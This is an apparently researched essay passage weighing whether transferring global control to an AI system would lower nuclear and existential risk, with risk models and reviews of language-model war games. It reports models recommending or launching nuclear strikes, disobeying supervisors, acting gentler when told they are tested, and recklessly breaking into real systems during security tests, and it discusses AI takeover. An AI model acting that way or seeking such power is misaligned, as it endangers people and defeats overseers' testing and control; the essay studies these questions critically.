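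Those estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and on how people respond to food shortages. In 2018, a team at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Nobody can test either model on a real nuclear war, although large wildfires provide some evidence about how smoke rises. The estimates of famine also assume that international food trade stops. Rationing food and feeding people the crops now grown for animals could save many lives, but a war might destroy the fuel supplies, ports and governments needed to do so.

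Even the highest of these estimates falls well short of extinction. If five billion people died, about as many would remain as were alive in 1960. The survivors might still fail to recover, but only if several more things went wrong after the famine, such as disease, further wars and the loss of industry.

Forecasters accordingly consider human extinction from nuclear war far less likely than nuclear war itself. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 per cent, about one fifteenth of the chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.074 per cent, about one fifty-fourth of the chance that a tenth would die. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 0.1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe from nuclear war within a century.

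Very small probabilities like these deserve even less trust than the forecasts of nuclear war, because nobody can check them against anything similar. More recent warnings do not always add new evidence. In October 2026, a commission on health threats set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* said that nuclear war followed by famine carries a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson 2026) explains that the commission drew on expert opinion and took its odds from the same 2022 tournament.

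The table puts the estimates side by side as annual risks.

| Event | Annual risk | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack | 0.6–1.2% | 81 years without one |
| More than 10 million nuclear deaths | 0.05–0.24% | Forecasts from 2024 |
| At least 10% of humanity killed | 0.05–0.11% | Forecasts from 2022 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.001–0.007% | Forecasts from 2022 |

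The risk of any nuclear attack is roughly a hundred to a thousand times the risk of extinction. Huer predicts that nuclear holocaust is certain without clearly separating these two risks, but how much danger a handover to AI would have to remove depends largely on which one is meant. Supporters of control by AI can make a serious case without the threat of extinction, since a war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about ten times as many people as the Second World War. But humanity could recover from such a war and change how it governed itself, whereas a transfer of power to an AI system might be permanent.

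## How dangerous must human rule be before handing over control lowers the risk?

Handing control to an AI system lowers the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe only if the transfer is less dangerous than the human rule it replaces. If human rule carries a 0.1 per cent annual risk of such a catastrophe, the transfer must have less than a 9.5 per cent chance of going irreversibly wrong to reduce the overall risk over a century, even if the AI system then rules perfectly. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI range from about 2 to 70 per cent, and there is no track record to check them against.

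### State risk and step risk

The comparison uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up the longer a condition lasts, as when people live with nuclear arsenals. People incur a step risk once, by making a transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that people have a reason to leave a dangerous state as soon as they can. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because it does not usually depend on how long the transition takes.

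Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but may give the patient many years of better health. If the analogy is applied to handing control to AI, human rule is the disease and the handover is the surgery. This comparison is fair only if human rule is likely to end in catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

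A handover would also leave some state risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that an AI system with the wrong goals might cause extinction long after taking over, once it had learned something new or gained a new ability.

### The break-even point

Let λ be the annual risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe under human rule, and μ the annual risk that remains under control by AI. Let *p* be the chance that the transfer itself goes irreversibly wrong, for instance because the system has the wrong goals and nobody can remove it. Over *T* years, the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is:

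- 1 − e^(−λ*T*) under human rule
- *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−μ*T*)) under control by AI

The first formula adds up the annual risks, accounting for an unrecoverable catastrophe happening only once. In the second, either the transfer fails, or it succeeds and the remaining risk builds up over *T* years. Handing over control lowers the total risk if *p* is below 1 − e^(−(λ − μ)*T*).

Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent, which is within the range of best estimates based on 81 years without a nuclear attack, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of never recovering from such a war. Then λ is 0.1 per cent, and the risk over a century of human rule is 9.5 per cent. If AI control removed all further danger (μ = 0), a handover would lower the risk only if *p* was below 9.5 per cent.

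The table changes one input of this example at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest *p* at which a handover helps |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.5% |
| Annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Annual risk of nuclear war is 3% | 26% |
| Chance of no recovery is 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| Chance of no recovery is 1 in 2 | 39% |
| AI rule is half as risky as human rule (μ = 0.05%) | 4.9% |
| AI rule is as risky as human rule (μ = 0.1%) | 0% |
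| Period is 50 years | 4.9% |
| Period is 1,000 years | 63% |

The chance of no recovery deserves the most scrutiny, because it affects the answer as much as the risk of war does and there is even less evidence about it. One in ten is probably too high. The 2022 forecasts of extinction from nuclear war imply an annual risk of 0.001 to 0.007 per cent, which would put the break-even point between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent, and Ord's estimate for nuclear war would put it at 0.1 per cent. On these figures, fear of nuclear war could justify a handover only to a system that people had extremely strong reasons to trust.

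A supporter of control by AI can object that a century is an arbitrary period. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should at some point deploy a superintelligent system, however dangerous it is. Both this result and Huer's prediction of certain catastrophe hold only if the risk never fades. If λ started at 0.1 per cent and fell by 2 per cent of its value each year, the break-even point would stay below about 4.9 per cent, however long the period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a common view that the risk is temporary, with humanity passing through a "time of perils" that will end in either lasting safety or ruin.

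A long period is also a weak reason to hand over now, because people could still do so later.

### The value of waiting

In the example, waiting ten years before a handover adds about one percentage point of risk from human rule. Waiting lowers the total risk if it reduces *p* by at least that much. A fall from 20 to 19 per cent would be just enough, since the total risk would be 19.8 per cent instead of 20.

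In Binder's model, waiting another year lowers the total risk as long as *p* falls during that year by more than λ(1 − *p*). Suppose λ is 0.1 per cent and safety research cuts *p* by 10 per cent of its value each year. Waiting would then lower the total risk until *p* reached about 1 per cent, which would take about 30 years from a starting value of 20 per cent. The total risk would be 3.9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for handing over at once and 9.5 per cent for a century of human rule.

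The result depends heavily on the pace of safety research. If *p* started at 20 per cent and fell by only 1 per cent of its value a year, it would still be above 7 per cent after a century, and handing over control at any point in that century would be no less risky than continued human rule.

McAleese (2022) guesses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. By Ord's estimate, nuclear war adds only about 0.001 percentage points of existential risk a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about a thousand times as much risk as it adds from nuclear war. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but the comparison would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

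Time helps only if researchers use it well, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of irreversibly losing control of it. A developer that works on safety first and resumes development later can cut this to 8 per cent only if safety research is productive enough. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement.

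Gan also points out that AI carries its own state risk, because a dangerous model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use. Delay therefore adds less risk before such a model exists than after companies have deployed it.

Bostrom reaches a far more permissive result by counting only the years of life left to people who are already alive. He supposes that superintelligent medicine would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching superintelligence would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. When he allows for safety progress, he often finds that a delay of months or a few years is best.

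Bostrom's calculation gives the argument from violence little support, because most of the gain comes from curing disease and ageing, which an AI system could help to do without holding authority over anyone. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom notes that an earlier paper of his showed that very long delays can be worthwhile when future generations are counted.

### Estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI

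The table lists some widely cited estimates and a few recent ones. The survey results come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on a panel of AI experts and forecasters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and Amodei, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the three individual estimates from 2026. Ord's figure is from *The Precipice*.

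| Source and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, by 2025 | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
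| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2026 | Human extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

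Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic, and humanity could easily recover from that.

The answers also depend on who is asked, and how. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent before the discussion, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the framing of the researchers' survey questions encouraged alarm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports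 an overall answer of about 10 per cent when 241 language models were given the survey question. That adds little evidence, since the models learned from what people had written.

These figures mostly cover the whole danger from AI, including systems that seize power nobody meant to give them, so none is an estimate of *p*. A transfer that governments prepared for years might be safer than such a seizure, but it might also be more dangerous, because the system would start with weapons and legal authority that a rogue AI would have to acquire.

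The word "disempowerment" is also ambiguous. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), the commenter Matthew Barnett objects that it could describe people who receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well, as well as people whom AI systems oppress forever. A permanent handover that went as planned might count as disempowerment too. The formula above favours control by AI because it counts only transfers that go wrong and does not count the loss of self-government as a harm.

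### Why *p* has no track record

Estimates of λ can at least draw on the record of wars, false alarms and 81 years without a nuclear attack. Nobody has given an AI system final authority over the world, so there are no successes or failures to count. The conduct of today's AI systems is relevant, but they are weaker than the systems in question and hold no comparable power.

A cautious experiment would not solve the problem either. Growiec and Prettner argue that there is no room for trial and error, because people could not correct a system once it had taken control. A trial in one city could reveal some faults, but the system would still be under human control, and its behaviour might change when nobody could switch it off.

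Estimates of *p* therefore rest on arguments. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose paper Leong summarises, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He relies on four premises:

1. It is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it.
3. Some of these systems will have goals their designers did not intend.
4. Such systems will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

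The probability of the conclusion depends heavily on confidence in the premises. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the conclusion at about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the conclusion drops to about 6 per cent.

Barnett disputes the fourth premise in particular. Many social scientists think that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a bargain would, even when their interests conflict, so he expects powerful AI systems to trade with people instead of attacking them. Dung replies that a sufficiently powerful, unified agent that cared nothing for people would probably try to take control. His reply seems especially relevant to a handover, because a system stronger than every army would have less need to bargain. But Barnett is right that existing models follow most instructions as people intend, which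 gives some reason to think alignment is achievable.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises Hubinger's estimate and others like it because no data support them. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat "10 per cent" as a measurement, but it does not justify treating *p* as zero. Anyone who proposes a handover still has to judge whether *p* is below the break-even point.

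### Could human rule be getting more dangerous?

Supporters of control by AI can reply that estimates of λ based on the past are too low. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could raise the odds of war between great powers and give small groups the skills of expert hackers and virologists. Bostrom also warns of swarms of autonomous drones and of political systems that stop working because people can no longer tell what is true. A long record of surviving older weapons would be weak evidence about the risks in such a world.

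A modest rise in λ would greatly increase the risk over a century. If λ started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every 20 years, that risk would be 59 per cent, so a handover with a 50 per cent chance of failing could still lower it. If λ rose to 1 per cent for a single decade and then returned to 0.1 per cent, the risk over the century would be 17 per cent.

Biotechnology strengthens this reply. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about one in 30 over a century, more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war. McAleese considers future technologies of this kind the best argument for building superintelligence sooner, because people might be unable to develop them safely without its help.

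Astronomy also gives a reason to think λ could be higher than it looks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, sets out Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's view that the state risk before superintelligence is low. People can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of other civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in our future, it is probably something other than an AI takeover, because an AI that colonised space would be visible too. However, the obstacle may lie in the past, since life may hardly ever begin. It could also be an AI that destroys its makers and stays on its own planet.

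The main difficulty with the rising-risk reply is that AI, which it offers as the cure, causes part of the rise. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15 per cent, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10 per cent. That leaves roughly 5 per cent for all other causes. If progress is slow, the risk from AI falls to 2 per cent and its share of the total falls from about two thirds to 30 per cent, which again leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. These subtractions are rough because they use medians from different questions. The experts also disagreed about whether any future catastrophe could be free of AI. Still, the forecasts suggest that most of the added danger comes from AI.

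Slowing AI development might therefore lower λ without requiring anyone to accept *p*, but it is uncertain whether governments would do it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state can prefer a pause out of self-interest if both fear catastrophe enough, but if they fear losing the race more, they race even when both expect it to end badly. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states deter a race by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, though such sabotage could itself start a war.

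A supporter of control by AI might answer that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a planned transfer to a well-tested system is better than an unplanned takeover by a bad one. This is a serious argument if no pause is possible, but it works only if developers can build a system they have good reason to trust. If they can, an unplanned takeover is also less likely, and they may be able to use the trusted system to guard against one while people keep the final say.

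Binder notes that a government worried about its own survival will accept more danger than is best for humanity. If that government thought it had a 1 per cent annual chance of being destroyed, and *p* was falling by 10 per cent of its value a year, it would hand over control when *p* reached about 9 per cent. For humanity as a whole, with λ at 0.1 per cent, it would be best to wait until *p* reached about 1 per cent.

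### Fat tails and irreversible choices

Fat tails are a reason for caution about both human rule and AI control. Under human rule, the worst war on record is probably not the worst possible one. But millions of human officials make different mistakes, many of them local, whereas one AI system in charge everywhere could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Most of the expected harm from AI control might therefore come from a single rare failure. Ten years of AI rule without a catastrophe would then prove little, because they would rule out only an annual risk above about 26 per cent. By the same test, 81 years without a nuclear attack rule out an annual risk above 3.6 per cent.

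If someone thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that λ is 0.001 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that it is 1 per cent, the average risk over a century is 6.4 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the higher value. A supporter of a handover can fairly use that average instead of the more likely low figure, but should then use an average for *p* too. The AI researchers' median estimate of *p*, 5 per cent, is below the break-even point in the main example, while their mean, 16.2 per cent, is well above it because a minority gave very high answers.

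An irreversible choice has the added disadvantage that people can no longer act on what they learn later. Suppose *p*, the risk from handing over control, is equally likely to be 2 or 30 per cent, and ten years of research would reveal which. Handing over now carries an average risk of 16 per cent, and keeping human rule for a century carries 9.5 per cent. Waiting ten years, and then handing over only if *p* turns out to be 2 per cent, carries a risk of 6.2 per cent, so comparing only "now" and "never" would miss the best option.

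Real tests would be less informative than that. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 70 per cent of the time. Even so, he finds that letting the launch date depend on test results is better than fixing it in advance. The benefit disappears if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

Human rule can also end irreversibly, and λ includes that danger. But after ten more years of human rule, people in the example would still have a 99 per cent chance of being able to hand over control, whereas after a permanent handover they could never take it back. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* offers one way to make a handover less risky. Governments could have one system decide how to keep the peace, a second check that the decision was within the first system's powers, and a third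 carry it out. Mistakes would then be easier to catch, provided that the three systems did not share the same flaw.

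## Would AI systems keep the peace better than people?

Nobody has shown that AI systems would keep the peace better than people. In war games, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) have often threatened nuclear strikes and sometimes launched them, although the results depend heavily on the model, the rules and even the wording of the question. A system more peaceful than any government could still cause a war by taking control, because states that expected to lose their power might attack first.

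### Why a machine might be more peaceful

People start wars partly because of weaknesses that a machine need not have. Governments strike first out of fear and keep fighting for revenge, and a tired officer can misread a warning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual arguments for using AI in such decisions: it can process more information than people, decide much faster and perhaps act less on emotion.

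AI might also help rivals trust each other's promises. If two states could inspect an AI enforcer's training and instructions, each might believe that it would punish whichever of them broke an agreement. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that such a system might also be a judge that nobody could sway, and might use its surveillance only to keep the peace. But the commenter doubted that it would add much. States can already threaten terrible punishment for breaking an agreement, and powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges. If governments do not want to be bound, a more reliable enforcer won't persuade them.

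The supposed advantages of AI systems also have drawbacks. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) points out that intense fear influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis. A system without fear might lack a restraint that people have. Speed can be dangerous too. The nuclear scares of 1983 and 1995 ended safely because people took a few minutes to check the warnings. More information would not have prevented the massacre in El Fasher, because governments had ample warning and did not act.

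### War games played by language models

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. In each game, eight copies of one language model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each of the five models tested played ten games from each of three starting situations, or 150 games in all. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, and the explanation it generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

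These models are long obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly reduce aggression. Instructions can reduce it too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the game with one small model. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random lowered the score by 48 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious adviser, but less so for anyone who wants a permanent ruler, because if fifty words can make a model more peaceful, other instructions might make it more warlike.

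Payne's simulated nuclear crises are longer and much more violent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, each leading a nuclear-armed state. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more extreme one than the one it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

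GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models, which exploited its restraint. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, both sides showed restraint, and the game lasted all 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling.

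A sole enforcer would have no equal to fear, so its position would be closer to the one in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), where a model advises the only state with nuclear weapons and the opponent cannot retaliate. The table shows how often each model recommended a nuclear launch, out of about 30 runs per case. The last column repeats the "already winning" case with the prompt in Japanese.

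| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning | Already winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
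| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

In English, four of the nine models recommended a nuclear launch every time, even though the state was already winning and had no need to launch. People would not want the use of nuclear weapons to depend on language, but Claude Sonnet's answers changed with it even when the strategic facts were the same. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English, the rate at which it recommended launching fell from 93 to 37 per cent.

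The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises between states, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but to use them in fewer than 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them. The answers were unstable, however. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since real states have different nuclear policies.

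### How people play the same games

The claim that AI would do better than people needs a human comparison, and most of these studies have none. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. They also cite older research in which war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. Payne summarises a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

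*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with students at American universities, using the same briefings and choices in four exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Both the students and the models took harsher actions in the second round than in the first. Gemini and Claude escalated most, and the students were somewhere in the middle. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. Matching the students' choices does not show that a model chose wisely, so the study does not strongly support either side. It suggests, however, that a model that chooses as people do at the start of a crisis may not do so later.

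### What a simulation cannot show

Some games reward aggression. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Many people would launch in a board game like that. Touchent chose the format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. Those refusals could be a better guide to how the models would behave in a real crisis.

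Tests can also make a model look more peaceful than it is. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured 20 recent models' stated willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero.

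The models' apparent priorities changed as well. The chance of winning was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths were the most important for 12 when it was included. This was mostly because the chance of winning counted for less, as the weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. But people deciding whether to hand over control would rely on tests, and a system that was gentler when it recognised a test could pass them without being safe to put in charge.

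A supporter of control by AI can object that all these models are far weaker than a superintelligence, which would see that war is wasteful. So far, little evidence supports the idea that intelligence brings restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, some of which, in simulations, disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Still, today's chatbots are so far from a superintelligence that these experiments can't settle how one would behave.

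### Conduct in real security tests

How AI systems act in the real world is better evidence than how they act in a game. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

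The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had a similar incident and later replayed it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to situations they believed were real.

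These incidents weaken the most natural defence of the war-game results, which is that the models were treating the scenario as only a game. A system that mistakes reality for an exercise might act as it would in one, and an AI enforcer would have weapons. But we can learn little from a handful of incidents about how often models behave this way. People are reckless too, as when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962 without permission.

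### One mistake everywhere

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the danger of a single system making the same mistake everywhere. In this example, the world has 100 regions, and the peacekeeper in each region has a 1 per cent chance every year of making an error that kills a million people. The table compares 100 peacekeepers who err independently with a single system that makes the same decision in every region.

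| | 100 independent peacekeepers | One system everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of at least 10 million deaths in a year | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Deaths in a year when the single system errs | – | 100 million |

The average is the same, but the single system is much more likely to produce an extreme outcome. It would also look safer for a long time, with a 60 per cent chance of going 50 years without an error. The independent peacekeepers would make a mistake in most years, and people could learn from each one before the next.

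Using several AI systems would help only if they failed for different reasons. If the errors of the 100 peacekeepers had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of yearly deaths, a measure of how much they vary, would be about 3.3 million, compared with 1 million if the errors were uncorrelated. For a single system it would be about 10 million.

Current models differ from one another but are not independent. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs and found significantly different answers to crisis questions in 27 of the 28 pairs. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their six models scored 0.41 with one another and 0.39 when the students were included, so the models were only slightly more alike than the mixed group. These scores measure agreement on choices, and the choices the models shared may not have been errors.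 Chupilkin's result is more worrying, because one sentence pushed 20 models from 13 families of developers in the same direction. A misleading signal in a real crisis might do the same.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) recommends combining models with different tendencies, much as a diplomatic team benefits from people who think differently. However, these models may disagree when a decision is urgent. One variant of the night-watchman proposal has an American and a Chinese system oversee each other, but it does not specify what happens if they disagree about an invasion of Taiwan.

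Human errors are also correlated. Governments share false beliefs, and their reactions to one another's mistakes can turn small wars into large ones. An AI enforcer that stopped wars from escalating would remove part of that danger but add the danger of its own failures, and nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

### Would taking control start a war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to a conflict between people and AI. In this theory, two sides want to divide something valuable, and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, each can expect 40 per cent of the original prize from fighting. Both would do better with any deal that gave each side more than 40 per cent, so the theory explains war by looking for what prevents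 such a deal.

One obstacle to a peaceful deal is hidden information. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, and no deal can give both of them that much. Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree often about their chances of winning. They have never fought a war, an AI system's test scores do not translate into chances of victory, and many people may assume that a machine could never be a serious opponent.

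A second obstacle is shifting power. Suppose that people have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have only a 20 per cent chance later, that war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that whoever wins now keeps the rest in both periods. Fighting now gives people an average of 64 per cent of the prize. If they keep the peace, the AI could give them everything today, but later they could insist on only 16 per cent, the amount they could then expect from a war. That averages 58 per cent, so they would do better to fight now. The AI could promise to stay generous, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Goldstein adds that some bargains themselves shift power, such as an agreement about whether people may switch an AI system off. Handing over final authority would be the most extreme bargain of this kind.

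A war between people and AI could be hard to limit once it began. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often restrain themselves at obvious lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein calls these lines focal points and thinks many would be missing in a war with AI. The AI side might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

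Goldstein analyzes AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. A vastly stronger system would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants. The danger he describes is therefore greatest before a handover, while AI systems are growing stronger and people might still win a conflict.

States could fight over a handover even if the AI system did exactly what its makers wanted. Neyman fears a nuclear strike by a state that is losing the race to superintelligence, and the logic of shifting power explains why. If a rival is about to gain a system that can disable every missile, a state's nuclear deterrent may be useless within a year. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a much smaller shift in power. Such attacks are not inevitable, though. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to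 stop it from building an atomic bomb.

Neyman's remedy is an agreement that the major powers can verify. Neyman admits that full transparency may be too much to expect, but thinks the powers could plausibly come to mostly trust the process. Reaching agreement might also require exceptions, perhaps even one that allowed China to invade Taiwan. The agreement would then not cover one of the wars most likely to draw in two nuclear powers.

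The speed of AI progress makes agreement harder. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden shifts are the most dangerous. Neyman thinks the night-watchman plan makes most sense if people are still making most important decisions themselves a year or two before superintelligence arrives. The plan is therefore designed for the conditions in which a peaceful transfer would be hardest to arrange. Goldstein favors limiting how fast AI systems improve and measuring their abilities better, which would give states more time to agree and make them less likely to misjudge one another.

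A comparison between human rule and AI rule has to include the risk of war during the transfer of control. A 5 per cent chance of nuclear war during the transfer would match the total risk from about five years of human rule if the annual risk is 1 per cent, or about 50 years if it is 0.1 per cent.

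## If AI could reduce violence, would that justify taking control?

Reducing violence would justify AI taking control only if good results were enough to give a ruler the right to rule and nothing less would work. The claim that nothing less would work is weak for civil wars, where UN peacekeepers have probably cut the risk of renewed fighting by half or more. It is stronger for wars between nuclear powers, which no peacekeeping force could stop.

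### What peacekeepers achieve

The UN tends to send peacekeepers where peace is most fragile, so a raw comparison makes peacekeeping look useless. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, corrected for this as far as the data allowed. The study covers 115 civil wars, 41 of which had international peacekeepers afterwards. It estimates the risk of peace breaking down at each point, given that peace has lasted until then, and controls for how the war ended, how many people died and how rich the country was.

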